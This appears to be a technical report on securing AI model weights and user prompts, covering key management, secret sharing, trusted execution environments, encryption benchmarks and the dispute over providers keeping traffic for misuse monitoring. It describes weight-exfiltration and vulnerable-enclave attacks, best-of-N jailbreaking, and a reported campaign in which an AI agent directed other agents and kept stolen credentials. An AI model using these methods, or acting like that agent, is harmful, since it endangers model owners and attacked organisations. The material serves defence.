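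Most of the requirements for key storage concern the AI accelerators, the specialised chips that run the model. Each chip needs a separate secure component to hold its keys, so that the host computer cannot read them. When encrypted weights arrive, the chip must block the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting them. It must encrypt anything it sends back before restoring that access. The chips must also encrypt the data they send one another, because a large model runs on many chips and an intruder could otherwise tap the cables between them.

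Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in sequence, made by different manufacturers, so a flaw in one device's key management leaves the other layer intact. Thiergart and colleagues are not sure that even this would protect a long-distance link from a determined state, so they want large transfers of weights to use encrypted disks instead.

No company can buy all of this today. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host's processor for memory isolation, and that commercial vendors don't promise protection against physical attacks. Owners would have to persuade chipmakers to add the missing features before the next designs are final.

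The draft calls for a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave, as a last line of defence. RAND suggests at most 50 gigabytes a month at SL5 for a fully isolated network. At that rate, stealing a two-terabyte model would take 40 months. A thief could shorten this to 10 months by copying only four bits of each 16-bit weight, which RAND warns may be enough for a decent model. The experts argued heatedly about such limits, with some calling them incredibly useful and others calling them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

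Limiting how fast data can leave an enclave protects weights much better than it protects keys. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes, so it can get out under any limit that lets useful work continue. A thief who has copied an encrypted backup from ordinary cloud storage needs to extract only those 32 bytes from the enclave, rather than two terabytes of weights. Owners therefore have good reason to guard encrypted copies almost as closely as readable ones, especially since a thief can store them in the hope of decrypting them later.

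### Three places for the KMS

A model owner also has to decide where the KMS that guards the weights should run. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three options.

The most convenient place to keep the keys is the key management service (KMS) of the cloud company that hosts the model. It needs no engineering, and some of these services can already restrict decryption to a trusted execution environment (TEE). But the cloud company has physical and network access to its own KMS and could in principle bypass that restriction.

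An owner can instead run a KMS on its own machine, perhaps in its own building. This prevents an intruder in the cloud account from editing the policy, but someone who breaks into the owner's machine could still edit it, although Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that the arrangement removes this risk. The owner also has to secure a connection across an outside network, build a KMS that doesn't leak keys, and write software that correctly checks the TEE's proof of identity. The last two are hard engineering jobs.

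The strictest option puts the KMS inside the TEE, so that the key is created there and never leaves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's top two levels as effectively requiring this. But some current TEEs have no permanent storage, so the KMS would have to run without interruption and keep the key in encrypted memory. A power cut would then destroy the key. Losing the key to a deployed copy of the model is a nuisance, but the owner can encrypt a fresh copy from the master. The key to the master copy has to survive power cuts, so it must be stored elsewhere.

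For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic also consider training inside a TEE, so that even the owner's staff never have direct access to the weights. Owner control would then mean that the company controls the weights through its procedures and no single person there does.

For most models, the cloud KMS is probably the right choice. RAND advises organisations at the lower security levels to use established security products, because home-made ones are more likely to add weaknesses than remove them. The case for owner-controlled keys is stronger when state agencies are a realistic threat and the owner can afford specialists.

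### Whoever edits the policy can decrypt

Anyone who can edit a key's policy can in effect decrypt the weights, as in the earlier example of the hijacked administrator account. The same is true of anyone who can reset an administrator's password or give someone else the right to edit the policy. An owner who counts only the names in the policy may find three when 30 people could obtain the weights.

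Separating duties helps because a thief needs both the encrypted file and permission to decrypt it. An owner can let one team edit the key policy but not read the storage that holds the file, and let the model's servers read the storage but not edit the policy. Someone who takes over a policy editor's login can grant themselves decryption rights but has nothing to decrypt. The arrangement fails if a master account can grant itself every permission, so logging in to that account must also require two people.

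Approval rules make hostile edits harder still. At SL3, RAND calls for at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code, with no way to force a change through. At SL4, it adds a wait of at least 24 hours for changes to the code that controls access to the weights. Without the wait, an attacker who had taken over two employees' laptops could propose and approve a change overnight. The same rules would suit a key policy, where a one-line edit can do as much damage as new code.

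Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the KMS offline for particularly risky models and connecting it only when a server has to decrypt the weights. This works because a server needs the key only when it loads the model. If a company restarts a restricted model once a month and each restart takes half an hour, the KMS is online for six hours a year. An intruder with a valid login cannot connect to it the rest of the time. However, a server that crashes at night may have to wait for someone to bring the KMS back online. A popular service that adds servers all day would need the KMS online almost constantly and would gain little. Taking the KMS offline also does not protect weights that are already in a server's memory.

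### Splitting a key among custodians

Thiergart and colleagues let companies enforce the two-person rule either with approval software or by splitting the key itself. Whoever controls the approval software may be able to skip the approval. A split key is harder to bypass, because no usable key exists until enough people contribute their parts.

In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for splitting a key among several custodians. It hides the key as one point on a line and gives each custodian a different point on the same line. Any two custodians can combine their points to find the line and recover the key, but one custodian can't, because countless lines pass through a single point. This is better than cutting a 256-bit key in half, which leaves a thief who has one half with only 128 bits to guess and destroys the key if either half is lost.

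In this small example, any two of three custodians can recover the secret number 5. All arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11, so 14 and −8 both become 3.

1. The owner picks a random slope, here 3, which gives the line *f(x) = 5 + 3x*. The secret is the value at *x* = 0.
2. The owner calculates three shares: *f*(1) = 8, *f*(2) = 11, which becomes 0, and *f*(3) = 14, which becomes 3. Anna gets (1, 8), Ben gets (2, 0) and Carla gets (3, 3). The owner then erases the secret and the slope.
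3. Anna and Ben can recover the secret. The slope between their points is (0 − 8) / (2 − 1) = −8, which becomes 3. Going back one step from Anna's point gives 8 − 3 = 5.
4. Ben and Carla can do it too. Their slope is (3 − 0) / (3 − 2) = 3, and going back two steps from Ben's point gives 0 − 6 = −6, which becomes 5.
5. For Anna and Carla, the values differ by 3 − 8 = −5, which becomes 6. Over two steps, that is a slope of 3, and again 8 − 3 = 5.

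Anna learns nothing about the secret from her point alone. If the secret were 0, a slope of 8 would fit her point; if it were 1, a slope of 7 would fit, and so on. Each of the 11 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the owner chose the slope at random, so all 11 remain equally likely no matter how fast her computer is. For a real 256-bit key, the owner can use a prime number larger than 2²⁵⁶ in place of 11.

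The method extends to any threshold. To require *t* of *n* custodians, the owner replaces the line with a random polynomial curve of degree *t* − 1, which *t* points determine. The key then survives the loss of *n* − *t* shares and stays secret even if *t* − 1 custodians collude. A two-of-three scheme tolerates one lost share and one dishonest custodian, and a three-of-five scheme tolerates two of each. This only works if the custodians are independent. If one administrator controls three cloud accounts that each hold a share, those accounts count as a single custodian.

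A split key is vulnerable when custodians combine their shares, because the computer that combines them briefly holds the whole key. In *EigenAI*, Ribeiro Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) describe one way to protect the key at that point. Their company's service, which lets outsiders check whether an AI answer came from the stated model, splits a private key among several key servers. Each server releases its share only to a TEE that proves it is running approved code, and the shares are combined inside the TEE. This key protects users' prompts and results, but an owner could protect a key to model weights the same way.

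### Encrypting two terabytes

A two-terabyte weight file exceeds the limit on how much data AES in Galois/Counter Mode (AES-GCM), the usual cipher in envelope encryption, can encrypt with one combination of key and nonce. The limit is about 64 gibibytes. A nonce is a number that the software must never use twice with the same key.

The limit comes from how the mode works. It encrypts a counter that goes up by one each time, which yields a stream of random-looking bits, and mixes 16 bytes of this stream into every 16 bytes of data. The counter has 32 bits, so it runs out after about 2³² steps:

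2³² × 16 bytes = 2³⁶ bytes = 64 GiB, or about 6.87 × 10¹⁰ bytes

Beyond that point the stream would repeat. Anyone who found two stretches of data encrypted with the same stream could cancel it out and learn how they differ. Dividing 2 × 10¹² by 6.87 × 10¹⁰ gives 29.1, so the owner must split the weights into at least 30 pieces and encrypt each with its own nonce or key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that owners may also exceed a cipher's limits by using one key for many models or by encrypting the same weights repeatedly.

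If the file is split into pieces and each is encrypted with AES-GCM, the check value reveals a change within a piece. It doesn't by itself reveal that someone has left a piece out or replaced it with the matching piece from an older version. The owner also needs a signed list of which pieces belong together and in what order.

### Weights on a customer's machine

Some customers want to run a model on their own computers, for speed or because their data may not leave the building. The owner then has to send its most valuable file to somebody else's premises. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CryptoTensors*, propose a file format for this. It extends Safetensors, a widely used format in which a readable header lists the model's tensors (its tables of weights) and says where each one starts. The process is envelope encryption with one data encryption key (DEK) per tensor:

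1. The owner's software encrypts each tensor under a fresh DEK and wraps every DEK with a master key.
2. It puts the wrapped DEKs, the location of the master key and the conditions of use into the header, then signs the header.
3. On the customer's machine, the loading software checks the signature and any local conditions, such as which device it is running on.
4. If the master key is held remotely, the loader sends the header and a description of the machine to a key broker, a server that releases keys. The broker checks the conditions again and returns the master key if they hold.
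5. The loader unwraps the DEKs and decrypts each tensor the first time the model needs it.

Encrypting each tensor separately also keeps the pieces small. The largest model that Zhu and colleagues tested, with 32 billion weights, has 707 tensors that average about 90 megabytes, far below the 64 GiB limit. Encryption added only 178 kilobytes to the file, but it increased the loading time in PyTorch, a common software library for AI, from 1.6 seconds to 95 and tripled peak memory use. In a test on one large tensor, decryption took only about 14 percent of the loading time and copying data within memory took most of the rest, so better software could probably remove much of the delay. The delay would matter little anyway for a server that loads a model once and runs it for weeks.

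An owner can even put such a file on a public website, because nobody can use the encrypted weights without the master key. The format therefore works well against someone who steals the file or a customer who forwards it, but badly against a customer who wants to read the model. After the last step, the decrypted tensors stay in the ordinary memory of a machine whose administrator works for the customer. The customer can also alter the loader to skip the local conditions. The broker's check is harder to avoid, but it relies on what the customer's machine reports about itself. Zhu and colleagues assume the attacker never gets the decryption keys, and leave the security of the broker and the delivery of keys to others.

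If every customer receives the same encrypted file and the same master key, one dishonest customer can unlock everybody's copy. The owner can easily give each customer a different master key, since this requires rewrapping only 707 short DEKs. But a customer who extracts the DEKs from memory can still publish them for anyone who has the file. To contain such a leak, the owner has to re-encrypt the whole model for each customer. Even then, encryption offers no protection once a customer copies the decrypted weights.

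The customer has good reasons to inspect the computer that runs the model. It paid for the machine, and a bank's security staff, for example, may have to inspect everything that runs on the bank's network. The model owner wants part of that computer to stay closed to them. Software alone cannot keep it closed, because whoever controls the operating system can normally read any program's memory. At SL4, RAND rules out third-party access to the weights, which would keep the most dangerous models off ordinary customer servers. Owners of less sensitive models can rely on contracts and accept some risk of theft. If they also want a technical barrier, they need a trusted execution environment (TEE) in the customer's machine that proves which code it is running before it receives the key.

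## The case for releasing keys only to verified hardware

A bank that uses an AI company's model on a cloud provider's computers wants to keep its contracts secret from both companies, and the AI company wants to keep its weights secret from the other two. The provider would rather be unable to see either, because then nobody can blame its staff for a leak. If one company's staff hold the keys, the other two have to trust that company's account of how its staff use them.

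Supporters of confidential computing would release the keys only to a program running in a trusted execution environment (TEE), not to any company's staff. The hardware must first produce an attestation, which is a signed statement identifying the program. All three companies can check the program's code beforehand, so they need to trust the code and the hardware but not each other.

The idea has wide support among security specialists. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts ranked confidential computing for AI fourth in importance among the priorities considered. Three of the authors work for Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs.

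### Isolating a program from its own computer

A TEE uses hardware to prevent the operating system from reading a program's memory, as it normally could. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory with keys that neither the operating system nor the hypervisor (the software that divides one machine among several customers) has. It also disables the debugging tools that would let an outsider pause the program and look at its data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who controls everything outside the TEE, including the disks, the network and the administrators' accounts.

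Some TEEs, such as Intel's SGX, protect a single application. Others, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) found TDX considerably easier to work with, because complex AI software runs in it much as it would on any Linux machine. But the owner has to trust much more code than with SGX, including the whole operating system, because a flaw in it could expose the data.

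Large models run on accelerators, which are separate chips with their own memory, so the protection has to extend to them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe several ways to do this:

- The accelerator is a TEE and does all the decryption. The main processor only passes ciphertext along and needs no TEE of its own.
- The processor and the accelerator are both TEEs. A program on the processor decrypts the data, then encrypts it again for the accelerator.
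- Only the processor is a TEE, and the hardware stops any other program from using the accelerator. The data travels between the two chips unencrypted, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this approach "not airtight".

Nvidia's chips use two TEEs. The driver encrypts each piece of data with AES-GCM and puts it in a "bounce buffer", ordinary memory that both the CPU and the accelerator can reach. The accelerator then reads it from the buffer. The accelerator releases the keys for this channel only after its own attestation has passed.

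A model too large for one accelerator also needs a link between accelerators. According to Chrapek and colleagues, Nvidia's H100 chips do not encrypt their own memory or NVLink, the fast direct connection between chips, so confidential traffic has to go through the host computer, which is slower. They write that the next generation, Blackwell, fixes both problems, though they could not test it.

### Releasing a key step by step

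Suppose an AI company stores its encrypted weights with a cloud provider and controls the key management service (KMS) that holds the key encryption key (KEK). The protocol that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe then works like this:

1. Approve. The company builds the program that will load and run the model, and computes its hash, called a measurement: *m = Hash(program)*. It adds *m* to the list of approved measurements in the KMS policy.
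2. Measure. The provider starts the program in a TEE, and the hardware computes the measurement of what it has actually loaded.
3. Make keys. The program creates a fresh pair of keys, a public key *pk* and a private key *sk*. The private key never leaves the TEE.
4. Sign. The hardware signs the measurement and the public key together: *document = Sign(hardware key, m, pk)*.
5. Check. The program sends this document to the KMS with the wrapped data encryption key (DEK). The KMS checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware and that *m* is on its list.
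6. Release. The KMS unwraps the DEK and encrypts it to the program's public key: *c = Encrypt(pk, DEK)*.
7. Decrypt. The program recovers the key, *DEK = Decrypt(sk, c)*, and decrypts the weights inside the TEE.

All of these messages pass through the provider's machines, and the provider can copy them, but the copies are useless without *sk*. If the provider modifies the program to save the weights to disk, the measurement changes and the KMS refuses to release the DEK. If the provider replaces the public key in a genuine document with its own, the signature no longer matches. The hardware has to sign the measurement and the public key together because a KMS that checked only the measurement might encrypt the DEK to an attacker's key.

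The company has to keep the list of approved measurements up to date. If it finds a security flaw in version 1 of its program and releases version 2, but forgets to remove version 1 from the list, an attacker who controls the provider's machines can still start version 1 in a real TEE. The attacker can then obtain the DEK with a valid attestation and use the flaw to read the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of such "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attacks (an enclave is another name for a TEE). They also warn against releasing keys to a TEE in debug mode, since an outsider can watch what it does.

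### What the NIST draft recommends

NIST's draft *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, May 2026) recommends encrypting a model before sending it to the cloud and releasing the decryption key only to a TEE that has passed attestation. The owner's policy may require an approved version of the model, up-to-date firmware and verified hardware. The set-up is a non-binding example, and Bartock and colleagues do not rule out other products.

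The draft divides the check among three services. A verifier examines the hardware's evidence and issues a signed token. A key broker compares the token with the owner's policy and, if everything matches, requests the key from the KMS. The KMS then applies its own policy, so a mistake in one policy won't necessarily release the key.

The demonstration runs on an Intel TDX machine in Microsoft's cloud and uses Intel's verifier and key broker. One of the three authors works for Intel. The demonstration decrypts a small model that predicts diabetes risk from eight facts about a patient, runs it on sample data, and then clears the model from memory. This shows the steps clearly, but the setup is much simpler than a language model spread over eight accelerators.

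The sample policy is not safe to copy unchanged. According to the text, the policy requires the machine's firmware and other protective software to be up to date, but the printed version sets that check to "false". It also lists no measurement of the program, so on its own it would release the key to any program running on genuine Intel TDX hardware, including one written to steal the model.

### Encrypting a prompt to the program

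The same protocol can protect a user's prompt, with the user's app doing the job of the KMS. In an ordinary AI service, the encrypted connection from the app ends at the provider's server, which decrypts the prompt and passes it on. With end-to-end encryption, only the program in the TEE can decrypt it:

1. The app asks for the attestation document and checks the hardware's signature and the measurement.
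2. It encrypts the prompt with a fresh symmetric key, and encrypts that key to the public key in the document.
3. The provider forwards the ciphertext to the TEE.
4. The program decrypts the prompt, runs the model and encrypts the answer for the app.

The provider cannot read the text of a request, even while the model is answering it. A customer-managed key for stored data does not protect text while it is being processed. The provider can still see which account sent the request, when, and roughly how long it was.

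The protection depends on the app making the check in the first step. If the provider writes the app and the check is missing, the provider can send its own public key and read everything. Cautious customers will want to write the checking code themselves, or at least inspect it.

The measurement covers the program that loads the model, but it may not cover the weights, which are usually loaded later. For users who need to know which model is answering, the program can hash the weights and have the hardware sign that hash too.

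One trusted execution environment can receive the weights encrypted with the model owner's key and the prompt encrypted with the user's key. The model owner then never sees the prompt, the user never sees the weights, and the provider sees neither.

### Checking the source code and the build

A measurement identifies a program but does not show that the program is safe. If the approved program sends every prompt to the model owner, the hardware will still sign its measurement. Each party therefore has to read the source code or have someone it trusts read it.

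The program's source can be shared for audit because the program itself needs no secrets. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe it as a general-purpose loader that receives the weights and prompts from outside. The same version can serve many models and may seldom need changing, so an audit stays useful for a long time. The model owner and the provider can share the source privately, but the data owner then has to rely on them unless they publish it.

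Reading the source code is not enough to verify a program, because computers run the compiled version, and whoever compiles it could add code first. A model owner might publish harmless source code and compile a version that copies prompts, or the provider might compile one that copies weights.

A reproducible build solves this, because anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file and therefore the same measurement. One party publishes its copy, and the others compile their own, check that they match and discard them. Every stage has to be reproducible, including packaging the program for the TEE, because even a date stamp in one file changes the hash. Where this is too hard, the parties can use analysis software to compare the compiled program with its source, or have an outsider they all trust build it. None of these methods helps if somebody has tampered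 with the compiler that everyone uses.

A firm of 20 people won't do any of this work. It can still benefit from other people's checks if its app accepts only measurements that the program's makers have published, because anyone can then check the program against its source. The scheme is much weaker if the provider can show each customer a different program.

Every attestation relies on the chip manufacturer's signature, so anyone who uses one has to trust the manufacturer. Amazon is both the manufacturer and the cloud provider for its Nitro system, so a customer who distrusts Amazon gains less from attestation. Researchers have also broken several secure enclaves, although RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats a vendor's description of enclaves as "tamper-proof against physical access".

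### What the protection costs in speed

Two sets of measurements, a year apart, suggest that well-configured TEEs slow language models only a little. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights on Intel server processors, and also ran the smallest version on an H100. Intel provided the processors and supported the research. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested newer models on a machine with eight B200 accelerators. They work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, but their method is sound because they ran each test on the same machine with the protection on and then off.

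| Hardware | Model and task | Speed lost to the protection |
|---|---|---|
| One Intel processor, SGX | Llama 2, answering | 5–6% |
| One Intel processor, TDX | Llama 2, answering | 6–11% |
| Two Intel processors, TDX | Llama 2, answering | 12–24% |
| One H100 | Llama 2 7B, answering | 4–8% |
| One B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B, answering | 34–39% |
| One B200, patched software | Qwen2.5-72B, answering | Typically about 1% or less, 6.5% at worst |
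| Four B200s, patched software | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights), answering | 1.5% |
| Eight B200s, patched software | MiniMax-M2.7, answering | About 3% |
| Eight B200s | Models of 41 and 43 billion weights, training | 10–13% |

On Intel's processors, much of the performance loss comes from encrypting data on its way to and from memory. Using two processors increases the loss, because the hardware also encrypts traffic between them and the TEE software often puts data in the wrong processor's memory. With SGX, the overhead on two processors reached 230 percent. Chrapek and colleagues turned off an option meant to speed up AI work by dividing a processor's memory into zones, because it raised the overhead from about 5 percent to 42 percent.

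Protected processors can be cheaper than confidential GPUs for light use. With few simultaneous requests, a rented confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as a rented protected Intel processor, but the two cost the same at 128 requests.

The loss of more than a third on a single B200 needs explaining, since encryption itself took very little time. Asad and Grunseid traced the loss to the way the processor and the accelerator communicate. To produce each token, the processor sends the accelerator a long series of small jobs. Sending one job takes 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 with the protection on, a difference of 12.25. When vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, ran a model with 9 billion weights, it sent about 185 jobs per step:

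185 × 12.25 microseconds ≈ 2.27 milliseconds

The measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds per step, and throughput fell from 1,772 tokens a second to 1,179. The remedy is to record the whole series of jobs as a single job, called a CUDA graph, and send it once. In a test program with 181 jobs per step, this reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

SGLang, another serving program, had a different delay. Normally, the accelerator starts on the next token while the processor collects the last one. With the protection on, the accelerator had to wait for each transfer to finish, and the share of time it was busy fell from 74 percent to 57 percent. Asad and Grunseid applied patches that hand the transfer to a separate worker, which eliminated almost all of the loss. Released versions of SGLang did not yet include this change by default, so a team that installs them unmodified may well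 lose a third of its capacity and mistakenly attribute the loss to the hardware.

Patches cannot remove the slowdown from encrypting traffic between accelerators. This traffic is heaviest while the model reads the prompt, so the slowdown is greatest for short answers. On eight B200s, the loss was 14 percent for answers of 256 tokens and about 1 percent for 2,048. Training slows down more because it involves constant traffic between accelerators. Loading a model also takes longer. At the 3.5 gigabytes a second that Asad and Grunseid measured in one test, filling a B200's 183 gigabytes of memory takes 52 seconds, compared with under 4 seconds without protection. They did not measure the time for attestation or for starting the protected machine.

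For most services these slowdowns are small enough that speed is no longer a good reason to reject TEEs. A company training a model might still object to paying for 10 percent more computing time.

### Computing on data that nobody decrypts

Some cryptographers prefer homomorphic encryption because it does not require trusting a chip manufacturer. The prompt stays encrypted even while the model processes it, so its protection depends only on mathematics.

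CKKS, the usual scheme for running language models on encrypted data, can only add and multiply encrypted numbers and shift their positions, so the server has to approximate every other function in the model using additions and multiplications. Each multiplication also uses up part of a ciphertext's capacity for further calculation, which the server has to restore repeatedly with a slow operation called bootstrapping.

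Running a language model under fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) has become much faster but remains far from practical. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 366 seconds on one H100 to process a prompt of 128 tokens, perhaps 100 words. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 85.3 seconds on one accelerator of a different type and 21.6 on eight, and cites 20 seconds for a specialised system, Sylph. For comparison, Asad and Grunseid ran Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size, on one protected B200 with unpatched software, and it took 0.41 seconds on average to begin an answer while handling 64 requests at once.

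Those homomorphic times cover only reading the prompt. Writing an answer is harder because the server has to process every candidate token to choose one without learning which it chose. According to *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026), a single token from GPT-2 small, a tiny model from 2019, took 4,668.5 seconds (78 minutes) on an H100 before any optimisation. *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model* (2025) reports 1.61 seconds per token, but only when about 1,000 tokens are processed together, and the time grows with the size of the small set of weights added in fine-tuning.

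Homomorphic encryption also protects less than a TEE. In Fan and colleagues' system, the server holds the weights unencrypted. This suits a model owner that runs its own computers, but an owner that rents them would expose its weights to the provider. The system also assumes that the server performs the calculation as specified, whereas a TEE's attestation shows which program ran.

Secure multi-party computation splits data among several servers so that none of them can read it alone. Suppose a user wants to multiply the secret number 5 by 3, using arithmetic modulo 11 as in the earlier example of a split key. The user picks 9 at random for one server and sends 7 to the other, since 9 + 7 = 16, which is 5 modulo 11. Neither share alone reveals anything about the 5. Each server then multiplies its share by 3. The first gets 27, which reduces to 5, and the second gets 21, which reduces to 10.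 The user adds these results to get 15, which reduces to 4, the same as 3 × 5 modulo 11.

Multiplying two secret numbers is harder because the servers have to exchange messages, and running a language model requires this constantly. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security in AI services, reports that PUMA, a three-server system, needs about five minutes per token for a 7-billion-weight model. *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model* (2025) lists 200 seconds for PUMA and 832 for BumbleBee, which needs only two parties. These systems can hide the weights as well as the prompt. But if the operators secretly pool their servers' shares, they can read everything, so the user needs operators who will not collude.

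Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, combine a TEE with an ordinary accelerator. The TEE keeps the prompt and the answer, and the accelerator, which holds the weights, receives only disguised numbers. Suppose part of a prompt becomes the numbers (4, 5) and the weights are (2, 1), so the right result is 4 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 13:

1. In advance, the TEE sends the accelerator a public pattern, (1, 2), and gets back 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4.
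2. It picks a secret multiplier, 3, and adds 3 × (1, 2) = (3, 6) to the prompt. The accelerator receives (7, 11).
3. The accelerator returns 7 × 2 + 11 × 1 = 25.
4. The TEE subtracts 3 × 4 = 12 and has the right result, 13.

Huang and colleagues report that this cut the success rate of attacks that reconstruct a prompt's tokens from over 97.5 percent to 1.34 percent. But the provider can still learn something about the prompt from the equations. It knows that the disguise is a multiple of (1, 2), so it can cancel the disguise by doubling the first number and subtracting the second. This gives 2 × 7 − 11 = 3, the same result as for the real prompt, 2 × 4 − 5 = 3. Using more patterns would leak fewer such facts about the prompt but reveal more about the weights to the client. An attack designed around this weakness might do much better than the ones Huang and colleagues tested.

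For now, only a trusted execution environment lets a large model answer at normal speed without exposing the prompt. Homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation may suit small models and jobs that can wait.

### Auditing a model without receiving it

TEEs could also help regulators. An outside auditor may want to test whether a model gives dangerous answers, but the owner won't hand over the weights. The auditor has reasons for secrecy too, because an owner that sees the test questions can train the model to pass them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose that both send their secrets to a TEE:

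1. The TEE starts from a published program, creates a key pair and produces an attestation document.
2. The owner and the auditor each check the document. The owner then encrypts the weights to the TEE, and the auditor does the same with the test questions and the scoring code.
3. The program hashes everything it has received, runs the test in a sealed-off area and produces one overall score.
4. The hardware signs a statement that links the hashes of the model and the test to the score, and the TEE publishes it in a public log.
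5. When a user later sends a prompt to a model in a TEE, the program compares the model's hash with the log and stops if they differ. The user can then be sure that the answer comes from the model that the auditor tested.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro system, which could not use an accelerator. They had to compress Llama-3.1-8B to four bits per weight. On 500 prompts from each of three standard tests, the prototype produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary accelerator. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $2.61 on the same kind of processor without a TEE and $0.12 on the accelerator, so most of the extra cost comes from doing without an accelerator. They expected a version with protected accelerators to have an overhead as small as fivefold. That now looks pessimistic, because Asad and Grunseid measured an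 overhead of a few percent on Blackwell.

Compression is a more serious problem for an audit than cost. The compressed model scored 51.4 percent on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9 percent for the full model, so auditing the compressed model gives only rough evidence about the full one. The TEE can certify that the small model came from the large one, but not that the two behave alike. Larger protected accelerators would let auditors test the full model.

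The owner also has to accept that it cannot read the auditor's code, which might be written to leak the weights. However, the code can leak very little through a single score. A percentage with one decimal place has about 1,000 possible values, so each audit can reveal at most ten of the 16 trillion bits in a two-terabyte model.

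## The case for letting the provider's safety systems read customer traffic

A provider that cannot read a customer's prompts cannot tell when the customer is using the model to plan an attack on a hospital's network. AI companies therefore run classifiers, programs that check prompts and answers for signs of serious misuse. A classifier can check a request while the model is answering it, when the text is readable anyway, without keeping a copy. The dispute is over what the provider may keep afterwards, because OpenAI and Anthropic both believe a program can detect some misuse only by comparing many requests.

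Customers who want the provider to keep nothing ask for zero data retention (ZDR), but the provider may still keep some data. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and its cache may leave encrypted by-products of a prompt on its machines for up to 24 hours. Features such as uploaded files and batch jobs can also store data for ZDR customers. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on its software to block such features, so a programmer can use one that ZDR doesn't cover without seeing an error message.

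### Harmless one at a time

Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes an example of the problem. Someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Security engineers ask such questions every day, so neither conversation is suspicious by itself.

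Some rough arithmetic shows what comparison adds. Suppose the odds that an account belongs to an attacker are 1 to 100,000, and that there are five kinds of question that attackers ask ten times as often as other people. One such question raises the odds to 1 to 10,000, which is far too low to act on. If all five come from the same account, and each counts as separate evidence, the odds are even:

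(1 / 100,000) × 10⁵ = 1

The five questions aren't independent evidence, since an honest penetration tester might ask them all in an afternoon, so the true odds would be lower. But a classifier that keeps no record of earlier requests can only weigh one question at a time.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a cruder method, best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. If each has a 1 percent chance of success, the probability that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. Anthropic also wants to detect state espionage and data extortion campaigns. In September 2026 it reported an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next (summarised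 in Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*).

Customers have their own reason to want monitoring, because their credentials can be stolen. Requests sent with a bank's stolen API key look properly authorised, so the sign of theft is a change in behaviour. For example, an account that summarises contracts on weekdays might start probing other companies' servers at night. To detect that change, a monitor needs a baseline of the account's normal activity. Short-lived credentials also help, and they don't require anyone to store prompts. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which loosens the safeguards for vetted security professionals, requires customers to replace API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, its entry tier no longer allows long-lived keys.

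Detecting these cases requires keeping records for very different lengths of time. A burst of 300 similar prompts is obvious within an hour. Spotting a stolen credential might take a few weeks of records, though perhaps only of times and request types. A patient spy can work for months, and a provider that keeps records for only 30 days could not connect activity on day 1 with activity on day 40.

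A monitor could also keep scores and discard the text. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, points out that no system can detect behaviour over time without remembering something. Gogia thinks the companies disagree about how much of the original text they need besides such signals. The best argument for keeping text is that a score records only what the classifier was set to detect at the time. If someone later discovers a new attack technique, investigators can look for it in old text but not in old scores.

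### The thirty-day rule and the objections to it

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention of prompts and outputs for its most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable uses the same underlying model as Mythos but has extra safeguards and is open to more customers. The rule applied on every platform that offered the two models, and it has since covered their successors. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the retained data stayed with the cloud company. The rule changed retention only for organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), because Anthropic already kept everyone else's data.

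By default, no Anthropic employee could read the stored text. If an automated system flagged something, a small group of approved reviewers could look, and a log they could not alter recorded each time they did. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required otherwise. Eligible customers could add their own encryption key.

Anthropic predicted in its risk report, as quoted by Channel Insider, that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". According to Help Net Security, the main objection was to who would review the data. Anthropic's reviewers are not among the people allowed to read a law firm's privileged client papers. The firm could turn on retention for a single workspace and keep zero data retention elsewhere, but then it couldn't use the best models for its most sensitive work.

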